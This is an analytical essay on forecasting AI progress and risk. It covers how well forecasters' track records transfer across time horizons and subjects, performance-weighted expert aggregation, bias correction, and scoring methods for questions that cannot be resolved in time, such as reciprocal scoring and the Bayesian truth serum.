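In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, a bot run by Metaculus came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. Specialised systems did better. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that one from Preseen, a company he works with, came third in the same contest, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup in late August. When the summer Cup ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting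 on AI to predict the future* (2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

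## Whether a good record carries over to other questions

A forecaster's track record is a decent guide to how well they will do on questions of the same kind. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top group from one year to the next, and that forecasters' scores in successive years correlated at about 0.65.

A year-to-year correlation of 0.65 means that someone who scores 2 standard deviations above average one year should expect to score about 0.65 × 2 = 1.3 above average the next, because some of the first result was luck. If skill at forecasting elections had a correlation of only 0.2 with skill at some other kind of question, the same person should expect to score just 0.4 above average on those questions. How far to trust a successful forecaster about AI in 2040 depends on this second type of correlation,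 between skill at different kinds of question, which hardly anyone has measured.

### From three years ahead to 2100

The XPT's organisers tested whether short-range accuracy could show whose long-range forecasts to believe. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' views on the risks up to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations between accuracy and risk forecasts close to zero for every risk, none statistically significant. Accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones, so siding with the more accurate group does not help settle the dispute over AI and extinction.

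The comparison is between accuracy on short-range questions and opinions on long-range ones. Nobody knows yet whose opinions about 2100 are right, so the comparison doesn't show that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions.

A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and noise hides correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill rather than luck. If it is 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and concern about AI would show up as 0.15. With 169 participants the standard error is about 0.08, so the study would miss a correlation of that size about half the time, and more often after accounting for dropouts. A true correlation of 0.6 would show up as 0.3, which the study would be unlikely to miss. The result is therefore decent evidence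 against a strong link but only weak evidence against a modest one.

Combining subjects could also hide a link. The 38 questions covered AI, hydrogen, bioweapons and nuclear weapons, and skill at forecasting one may have little to do with skill at forecasting another. On the four AI benchmark questions, the experts, who were also more worried about AI, did better than the superforecasters. A reader who counted only those questions would side with the experts, but on little evidence, because the four results were nearly a single surprise.

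More XPT questions resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to compare accuracy over the first few years with accuracy over five to eight years. One of these questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Long-range forecasts of other technologies

Long-range forecasts about older technologies can now be scored because their dates have passed. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They counted a forecast as successful if it missed the date of the event by no more than 30% of the time horizon, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would succeed if the event happened between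 2007 and 2013. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more.

Kott and Perconti (2018) report a much more encouraging result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit where it only partly matched the description. The average score was 0.76.

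Kott and Perconti also describe a study in which forecasters in 1981 sorted 18 scenarios for mental health care into nine that would happen within 30 years and nine that wouldn't. The forecasters were right about 13. In a 1967 book, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. A panel for Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) judged fewer than half of those forecasts good and timely.

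| Study | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Albright | 33 | Panel judged it good and timely | Under 50% |
| Mental health scenarios | 30 | Right about whether it happened | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–29 | Technology existed anywhere by 2020 | 76% |

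Most of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from how the studies define a successful forecast. If someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would be ready in 2020, and it was ready in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count a success because the weapon existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count a miss because the 30% rule requires the weapon to arrive between about 2013 and 2027.

The military test is also generous in other ways. A prediction counted as correct if the technology had passed its trials, was on sale or was in experimental use in any developed country. Kott and Perconti didn't count technologies that arrived unpredicted, which they acknowledge is a profound limitation. They also turned statements such as "possible, if research succeeds" into flat predictions, so the 76% doesn't measure whether the writers were suitably unsure. Most of the statements said that something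 would exist, so someone who listed every weapon then under development might have done well. The mental health study is a better test in this respect, since half of its predictions were that something would not happen. Someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more of the 18 right about 5% of the time.

Three of these studies found that computing was easier to forecast than most technology. Kott and Perconti's sources scored 0.87 on sensors, communications and other information technology, and 0.65 on weapons, armour and vehicles. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communications were right. Albright suggests that these fields were easier to forecast because people could already see in 1967 that costs were falling steadily. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but couldn't tell why from their data.

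Trend-based forecasts also did well in a study of energy costs. Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts for six energy technologies with those of simple models that extend past cost declines, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost more often, and their medians were closer to it. Experts and models both underestimated progress for almost every technology.

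None of these studies tracks individual forecasters from short-range questions to long-range ones. Kott and Perconti chose not to compare their five sources, partly because a novelist isn't trying to be accurate. The studies show how accurate long-range forecasts have been, but almost no research has tested whether the people who forecast best at two years also forecast best at twenty.

### From technology to politics

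Whether accuracy carries over from one subject to another is easier to study, because forecasters don't have to wait decades for results. The superforecasters in the XPT had earned that title by forecasting geopolitics, and they were less accurate than the experts on AI benchmarks. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI an anomaly, where techniques that work on other subjects break down. He writes that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. He adds that some experts don't think there is anything to explain.

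Daniel Kokotajlo's record bears on the opposite question, whether someone who is good at forecasting AI can also forecast politics. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the future. For each year, he asked what the obvious next step was, given the one before. He reviewed the results with the editor Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

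Kokotajlo forecast much of the technical story well. He expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to improve their answers by writing notes to themselves, and then to work in groups he called bureaucracies, which resemble today's teams of agents. He also expected AI revenue to cover training runs of over $100 million by 2023 and the age of the AI assistant to arrive in 2026. His worst misses were about society. He expected a flood of AI propaganda, heavy AI censorship, and an internet split into separate systems for rival ideological groups.

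The split between technical hits and political misses has exceptions. Kokotajlo predicted American restrictions on selling chips to China, a political event, but put them in 2024 instead of 2022. He correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet be raising GDP growth in 2026. On the technical side, he thought agents would come from training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them on programming, mathematics and web research. He also expected the chip shortage to ease by 2024, and Collier points out that nearly all the new factories were late.

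Some of the political misses are also hard to grade. Kokotajlo says he was probably wrong about AI persuasion, but that the effect of bots on public opinion could be anything from negligible to as large as he predicted. Disagreements about capabilities can be settled within days with a benchmark score, but there is no comparable measure for propaganda. Even if forecasts on the two subjects were equally good, more of the technical ones would be clear successes.

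People also single out Kokotajlo's 2021 essay because it turned out well. Many people wrote about the future of AI that year, and the best of their efforts would look impressive even if luck played a large part. Kokotajlo himself says he was lucky with the exact years. His later forecast, *AI 2027*, is a fairer test, and it holds up respectably, with progress at roughly 65% to 75% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, whereas Kokotajlo thinks his first essay slightly underestimated how widely people would use AI.

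Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the weakness in politics now matters more. ("Alpha" is an investor's word for an edge over the market.) In her account, people earned good records by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously when others thought the results sounded like science fiction. But she argues that the effects of AI will increasingly depend on governments, voters and the economy. Extending those lines can't show whether the US and China will negotiate over AI, or whom voters will blame for lost jobs. She points out that in the *AI 2027* scenario China merges its AI laboratories' efforts by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

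Her main point seems right, and an example shows why it matters. Suppose a disaster requires both a new AI capability and a failure by governments to respond, and a forecaster gives the capability an 80% chance and the failure a 50% chance. The combined chance is 40%. If the capability estimate is right but the chance of failure should be 10%, the combined chance is only 8%.

Nardo's third argument is weaker. She takes it as a sign of trouble that *AI 2027* was less precise than the 2021 essay, despite more time, more people and a shorter horizon. But *AI 2027* also tried to describe AI that outperforms humans, which has no precedent, and a wide range can be the better forecast when little is known. She also relies on a list of hits and misses without counting the political forecasts or assessing how hard they were. Political forecasting isn't hopeless in general, since superforecasters became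 known for doing it well. It would be sensible for technical forecasters to estimate capabilities and political forecasters to estimate the response to them. Their combined forecasts may still be poor if the politics of AI has few precedents.

### Questions that begin with "if"

A good record on ordinary questions, such as "Will the Senate pass an AI bill?", may also fail to carry over to conditional questions on the same subject, such as "If the Senate passes an AI bill, will Chinese models take the lead?" Conditional forecasts are often more useful to a government because they bear on what it should do.

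AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on ordinary questions. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago on conditional questions and found they did significantly worse. The researchers he spoke to think the systems are still behind top superforecasters on such questions, but expect them to improve gradually.

Conditional forecasts are hard to score because we can observe only one course of events. If a bill fails, nobody learns what would have happened had it passed. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play it out many times to measure the effect. This lets them score each forecast, though the method assumes that the gap between ordinary and conditional forecasting is similar in the game and in the real world.

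### Giving more weight to better forecasters

If records carry over at least partly, an organiser can use them to combine a panel's answers, instead of counting every expert equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the best-known method for this, often called the classical model:

1. The experts answer some seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each quantity, they give a 5%, a 50% and a 95% point.
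2. The analyst counts how many true values fall below the 5% point, between the 5% and 50% points, between the 50% and 95% points, and above the 95% point. A calibrated expert should have about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the values in these gaps.
3. The analyst calculates how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to miss those shares by at least as much. This is the calibration score.
4. The analyst multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts with calibration below a cut-off get no weight, and the other weights are scaled to add up to 1.

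For step 3, let s be the share of true values that fall in a gap and p the share expected there. The analyst adds up s × ln(s/p) over the four gaps and multiplies the sum by twice the number of questions. For a calibrated expert, the result roughly follows a standard curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which the analyst uses to find the probability.

Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions, and the cut-off is 0.05. The information scores here are invented:

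| Expert | True values in the four gaps | Calibration | Information | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finn | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.6 | about 2/3 |
| Gita | 2, 7, 8, 3 | 0.27 | 1.1 | about 1/3 |
| Hugo | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0 |

Hugo gave the narrowest ranges, but eight of the 20 true values fell outside them, when he should have expected two. Suppose that Finn gives a milestone a 20% chance by 2035, Gita 50% and Hugo 90%. Equal weights would give a combined forecast of 53%. The classical model gives Hugo no weight, so its forecast is 2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 50% = 30%.

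Ignoring Hugo makes sense, but the method's treatment of Gita is questionable. A perfectly calibrated expert would get a calibration score of 0.27 or lower about 27% of the time, so her record is no real evidence against her. If every expert on a panel were perfectly calibrated, luck alone would still spread their scores fairly evenly between 0 and 1, and some would get several times as much weight as others.

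Analysts also usually choose the cut-off that makes the combined forecast score best on the seed questions, which makes the method look better than it is. A fair test holds back some of those questions for scoring. When Robert Clemen did this in 2008, the advantage over equal weights became much less clear, though a larger study by Abigail Colson and Cooke in 2017 found that performance weights usually still did better.

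For AI, the obvious seed questions are next year's benchmark scores and revenues. These would identify people who are good at benchmarks and revenues, and an organiser who wanted a forecast for 2040 would again be assuming that the skill carries over. In the XPT, weighting by accuracy would hardly matter, for a mathematical reason:

weighted average − simple average = covariance of weights and forecasts / average weight

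If forecasters' accuracy is uncorrelated with their views on AI risk, an average weighted by accuracy will be about the same as a simple average.

### Correcting a whole group's answers

Sometimes everyone on a panel errs in the same direction, and reweighting their forecasts can't remove the error. An organiser can instead estimate the size of the error from past forecasts and adjust new ones to correct for it. Bright Line Watch, a project that surveys American political scientists about the state of democracy, does this with its experts' forecasts.

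Little, in *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, compared the experts' past forecasts with what happened. They had given 69 damaging events an average probability of about 45%, and 22% of the events occurred. Only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50% happened, while 13 of the 16 above 75% did. Little fitted a smooth curve to these results to convert a past forecast into an estimate of how often such events occur. The curve leaves very high forecasts almost unchanged and lowers middling ones sharply. For example, in November 2024 the experts gave a 50% chance that the Senate's parliamentarian would lose her job by June 2025. The curve lowered this to 14%, and she kept the job.

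| Forecast | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Individual experts, corrected | 0.14 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 |
| Median of the experts, corrected | 0.10 |

Someone who gave every event a 22% chance would have scored 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.17, the same as the experts' uncorrected median. The experts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but without the correction, their pessimism cancelled out the benefit.

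The score of 0.10 probably makes the corrected forecasts look better than they are, since Little tested them on the same 69 events he used to fit the curve. Many of those events also belonged to the same few elections. A bigger worry is that politics changed just after the period the data cover. Within weeks of Donald Trump's return to office in 2025, Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025) described a "blizzard of executive actions". Forecasts that looked too pessimistic in 2024 might have been about right a year later.

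Bright Line Watch still uses the correction. In July 2026, its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) put the corrected chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede at 14%. Metaculus users gave 17%, and three AI forecasters gave between 26% and 42%. Bright Line Watch suspected the same pessimism in answers to conditional questions, such as whether a candidate who refused to concede would keep the winner out of office, but it published those answers uncorrected because it had no earlier forecasts of that kind on which to base a correction.

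### Whether to raise forecasts about AI

The equivalent correction for AI would be to assume faster progress than forecasters predict. The case for it is fairly strong. Todd found that nearly everyone except the company leaders had underestimated the pace of progress, and the XPT's participants had done the same on all four AI benchmarks a few years earlier. Some causes of these errors, such as extrapolating in straight lines, could easily recur.

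However, a correction fitted to those four benchmarks would be absurd. Superforecasters gave the outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and all four happened, so the best-fitting curve would turn 9.7% into 100%. Even a gentler correction would have had mixed results on AI Digest's forecasts for 2025. Raising the median forecasts substantially would have improved those for Cybench and OSWorld, but worsened the one for SWE-bench, which was already too high, and those for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, which were almost exact. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their minds much over the SWE-bench miss, because it might be due to chance. The same caution should apply when forecasts turn out too low.

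Adjusting forecasts toward faster progress would do more harm on practical questions. Forecasters expected AI to speed up experienced programmers in early 2025 and to help novices in a virology laboratory, but they overestimated the benefit in both trials. It is also unclear whether researchers' longer-range dates need adjusting. When Levermore graded the 2016 survey in early 2023, its score would have been clearly worse if all its dates had been a third closer, though its mathematics forecasts have since turned out to be far too late.

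Forecasters also learn from their own mistakes, so adjusting their new forecasts for old errors could correct for the same errors twice. LEAP's superforecasters, for example, became markedly more bullish between 2025 and 2026.

A partial correction is the safest response to this uncertainty. Suppose that forecasters gave 30% to a group of AI milestones and half of them happened. If the bias continues, the right figure for the next group is 50%. If it has gone, the right figure is 30%. The table gives the amount that each choice adds to the expected Brier score:

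| Forecast used | If the bias continues | If the bias has gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30%, no correction | 0.04 | 0 |
| 40%, half correction | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50%, full correction | 0 | 0.04 |

The half correction has the best expected score of the three if the chance that the bias continues is between 25% and 75%. The chance seems to be in that range for benchmarks a year or two away, so raising those forecasts somewhat is reasonable. For HLMI, there are no resolved forecasts from which to estimate a bias. Subtracting ten years from the researchers' forecast of 2047 because they predicted slower progress in mathematics than occurred would be a guess.

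## Forecasts that cannot be checked in time

The lack of resolved forecasts affects all of the most quoted questions about AI, such as when AGI will arrive and how much it will change society.

Often the date is too far away. Someone who is 45 now would be 119 in 2100, so the prospect of a good score on a question about that year won't motivate them much. Other questions depend on a vague term. LEAP's organisers told panellists that they would never resolve the question about AI's impact by 2040, because it is "inherently subjective", and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead.

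A forecast about human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, because otherwise nobody would be left to score it. The Brier score normally rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but here they score best by answering 0%, whatever they believe. If a forecaster believes extinction has a 20% chance and humanity survives, a forecast of 20% gets a score of 0.04, while a forecast of 0% gets a perfect 0.

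*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes adding scores for how well forecasters predict each other's judgments. These scores can be calculated without waiting for the outcome, but they are evidence of accuracy only if there is reason to think the other forecasters are right.

### Letting a panel decide

Intersubjective resolution means settling a question by what a panel will say rather than by an external fact. In spring 2026, LEAP asked for the chance that, at some point before 2100, more than half of its panellists would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

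The median expert gave an 80% chance. Panellists then gave dates, assuming that a majority would agree before 2100. The median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI has an even chance. For someone who gave all the median answers, the chance by 2050 is 80% × 50%, or 40%. The chance reaches 50% only when the curve of dates reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which happens in the late 2050s. (This is a rough figure for the panel, because the medians may come from different people.)

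Having a panel vote on the outcome leaves the voters to interpret a vague question. The institute's own post describes AGI using two standards, the 90th percentile and, in a footnote, the higher standard of beating the top human performance. The organisers have planned LEAP's surveys only until 2028, so a different panel may have to vote.

Nick Bostrom alone judges the XPT's question about AGI by 2030. Using one judge takes little effort and gives a clear answer, but forecasters are then partly predicting how cautious he is.

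A panel reduces the effect of individual judges' quirks. If five judges each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong 0.9% of the time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a sensible use of this, in which five mathematicians would decide whether AI's help with a Millennium Prize Problem was substantial. But if all five judges share a misconception, the majority is wrong as often as a single judge.

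### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In its first survey, LEAP described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and cuts years of research to months or less. The moderate scenario is in between. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress when asked in December 2030.

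The experts' average answers were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. In its November 2025 report, the institute presented these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

In an Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard's first objection was that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, which might push forecasts up. One of the report's authors replied that anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario. But the author agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching" when giving the results.

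Bouchard then raised a more basic problem, that a vote share isn't a probability. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote may have a 70% or 90% chance of winning, but almost certainly not a 55% chance.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separated three questions that are easy to confuse:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice?
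- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

LEAP had asked about the share. But a footnote in the report described a question about the probability of the panel's choice, and the main text presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress itself.

How much this matters depends on how united the panel will be. LEAP scores such answers by squared error, so a panellist's best answer is the share they expect on average:

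expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the probability of the scenario, a is the share of the panel that would choose it if it were the right one, and b is the share that would choose it if it weren't. If everyone will choose the right scenario, a is 1, b is 0 and the expected share equals p. The institute's original wording was correct in that special case. For a less united panel, the published averages imply different probabilities:

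| How the panel would vote | Rapid | Moderate | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All choose the right scenario | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| 80% choose it, 10% choose each of the others | 19% | 56% | 26% |
| 60% choose it, 20% choose each of the others | 7.5% | 72.5% | 20% |

The chance of rapid progress stays close to the published figure if the panel mostly agrees, but falls to a third of that figure if the panel is divided. Some division seems likely, since people already disagreed in 2025 about whether AI had reached the slow scenario.

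The table also depends on panellists having answered the question LEAP asked, and titotal doubts that all of them did. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios. One panellist, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted misreading it.

The institute had good reasons for asking how the panel would vote. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes, so the organisers can reward accurate forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will choose "rapid" whatever happens but can still provide useful information by predicting what his peers will say. Karger also argued that the error had no large effect on the report, which had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence.

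titotal accepted that the criticism concerned one question out of 18 and didn't invalidate the report. But one answer can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. He might answer 50% because he thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts his peers to recognise it, or because he thinks they will choose at random.

By 2 December the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. titotal recommended asking for both the plain probability and a prediction about the panel that can be scored. This would address both sides' concerns but make the survey longer.

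LEAP's later AGI question is better in one respect, because panellists gave the probability that a majority of the panel would say AGI existed, instead of predicting the share who would. If 80% of the panel would recognise AGI when it existed and only 10% would say it existed when it didn't, the majority would be right in both cases, so the probability of a majority saying AGI existed would equal the probability of AGI.

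### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Even when a panel will judge the outcome, forecasters may wait decades for its vote. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that can pay forecasters as soon as everyone has answered. The organiser puts people with good records into two separate groups and scores each person by the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median. If that median is 2050, an answer of 2045 gets a penalty of 25 and an answer of 2040 gets a penalty of 100.

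The idea is that people will aim for the truth because they expect the others to do so. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because each expects the rest to choose it.

But people can also settle on a worse answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. Answering 0 takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick search and 500 million takes serious modelling. Once all three have settled on the same number, whichever it is, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone.

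Only 500 million is stable if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and if everyone expects serious work to lead the others to the same number. The second condition is a lot to assume about AGI.

Forecasters also have to believe that the other group is unbiased. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize for matching others. The best answer is a weighted average:

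best answer = (α × own estimate + π × what others are expected to say) / (α + π)

Here α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. If the forecaster's own estimate matches what they expect others to say, they report it honestly. Suppose instead that a forecaster expects AGI in 2035, thinks the others will say 2055, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth. Their best answer is 2050. A larger prize may make people work harder, but it also moves this forecaster's answer further from what they believe.

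Private information causes a similar problem, because a forecaster gains nothing by using a fact that the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, but if each has only a 1% chance, it is about 61%. The person who finds it must also convince enough teammates to move the median.

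Karger and colleagues tested the incentive in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve by the end of the month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. People in the first group could win $100 for forecasts close to the outcome, those in the second for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and those in the third by lottery.

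The first two groups were about equally accurate, with median scores of −0.53 and −0.52 (lower is better), and both beat the lottery group's −0.34. On a measure that used people's full ranges, matching the superforecasters worked slightly less well than matching the outcome (−0.51 against −0.61).

This is good evidence that people will make a real effort to predict what experts will say, but it is weaker evidence for questions about AGI. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the experiment was closer to scoring people against a proxy for the truth than to reciprocal scoring. The superforecasters were trying to match the actual outcome, whereas two groups forecasting AGI would only be trying to match each other.

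A second study, in August 2020, shows how a shared error can persist. Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters to predict US COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies, and based bonuses on reciprocal scoring. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020, and many of the rankings agreed with later research.

But the forecasters badly underestimated deaths without a new policy. Their median forecast was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021 alone. Someone who had predicted 317,000 would have scored badly under reciprocal scoring, because the other team's forecast was far lower. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

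### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec, a behavioural scientist, proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 as a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Respondents answer a question and also predict how everyone else will answer. They earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

answer score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

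The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 30% of a panel answer "yes" when asked whether AGI will arrive by 2040, and the predicted share is 20%, each person who said yes gets ln(30/20), or 0.41. Each person who said no gets ln(70/80), or −0.13.

This can reward honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Suppose that everyone begins by thinking it equally likely that 60% or 20% of the panel believe in AGI by 2040. A believer is more likely to come from a panel with many believers, so Bayes' rule raises the believer's probability of the 60% panel from 50% to 75%. A doubter's probability falls to 33%. If the others answer honestly, the scores are:

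| Answer | 60% are believers | 20% are believers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| No | −0.34 | 0.24 |

A believer expects 0.11 (0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59) from answering "yes" and −0.19 from answering "no". A doubter expects −0.28 from "yes" and 0.05 from "no", so both do best by answering truthfully.

The argument requires a large group in which everyone starts with the same expectations and expects the others to be honest. AI experts may not start with the same expectations, since many have very different ideas about what their colleagues think. But Karger and colleagues cite evidence that Prelec's method makes people more honest in online surveys.

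Honest answers can still be wrong. Suppose 90% of a panel sincerely expect AGI by 2040 because they share a false assumption, and the panel had predicted that 75% would give that answer. Each person in the majority gets 0.18, while each of the 10% who are right gets −0.92.

The same comparison can sometimes identify a minority who know better. In 2017 Prelec and colleagues gave the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly answer "yes", but those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect others to get it wrong. "No" is therefore more common than the group predicted, which identifies it as the right answer. There may be no such minority for AGI, because nobody knows when it will arrive the way some people know the capital of Pennsylvania.

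Surrogate scoring, which *Replication Markets* (2020) describes, takes the group's mistakes into account. The organiser treats the group's verdict as an outcome that is sometimes wrong, and adjusts the Brier score for the error rate. If the verdict is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, the adjusted score after a "yes" verdict is:

(0.9 × Brier score if yes − 0.1 × Brier score if no) / 0.8

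If the verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, a forecast of 70% scores 0.04 when the verdict is "yes" and 0.54 when it is "no". If the event really happened, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.09, the same as the ordinary Brier score. The error rate is hard to find, and the organiser estimates it from everyone's predictions on many questions. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake, their agreement will make the verdict look more reliable than it is.

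### Nearer questions

An organiser can ask about something that will happen sooner instead of scoring a distant forecast against other people's opinions. One example is LEAP's question about when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks. Anyone using the result to learn about AGI still has to assume that the two are linked.

Suppose that Ines gives AGI by 2040 a 30% chance. She thinks AI has an 80% chance of reaching the eight-hour mark by the end of 2027 if AGI is coming by 2040, and a 50% chance if it isn't. If AI reaches the mark, her probability of AGI should rise to:

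(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 41%

If AI doesn't reach the milestone, her probability should fall to 15%. Jan also starts at 30%, but he thinks software tests are weak evidence about other work, so he gives the milestone an 80% chance with AGI and a 75% chance without it. His probability rises to only 31% if AI reaches the milestone and falls to 26% if it doesn't.

Before the result is known, Ines gives the milestone a 59% chance overall and Jan gives it about 77%. An organiser can score those forecasts in 2028, but the scores won't show whether Ines or Jan was right about the link, because that depends on what happens by 2040.

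LEAP's definition of AGI makes the assumptions behind such a link fairly clear. METR measures AI performance on software tasks, while the definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including many where success is hard to test. For the link to hold, progress in programming would have to carry over to those jobs at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel would have to agree that it had.

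Even a well-chosen indicator may do little to settle a dispute. In the 2023 discussions between people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it, the organisers looked for short-term questions whose answers would bring the groups closer together. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, they expected one of the best questions to close the gap by about 5%, or one percentage point out of 20.

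Forecasters can make their assumptions clearer by giving separate forecasts for different scenarios. The LEAP survey of May and June 2026 asked about major risks under specific scenarios for AI progress. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute explains that this partly isolates the extra risk from rapid progress. If a forecaster gives a disaster a 2% chance with slow progress and a 10% chance with rapid progress, readers can see how much of the forecaster's concern depends on speed.

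An organiser could also ask forecasters to write down in advance how each result would change their long-range forecast. If AI reaches the eight-hour mark by the end of 2027, Ines should then raise her forecast to about 41%. If she stays at 30%, she should point to other evidence that lowered her estimate, or admit that she no longer believes in the link.
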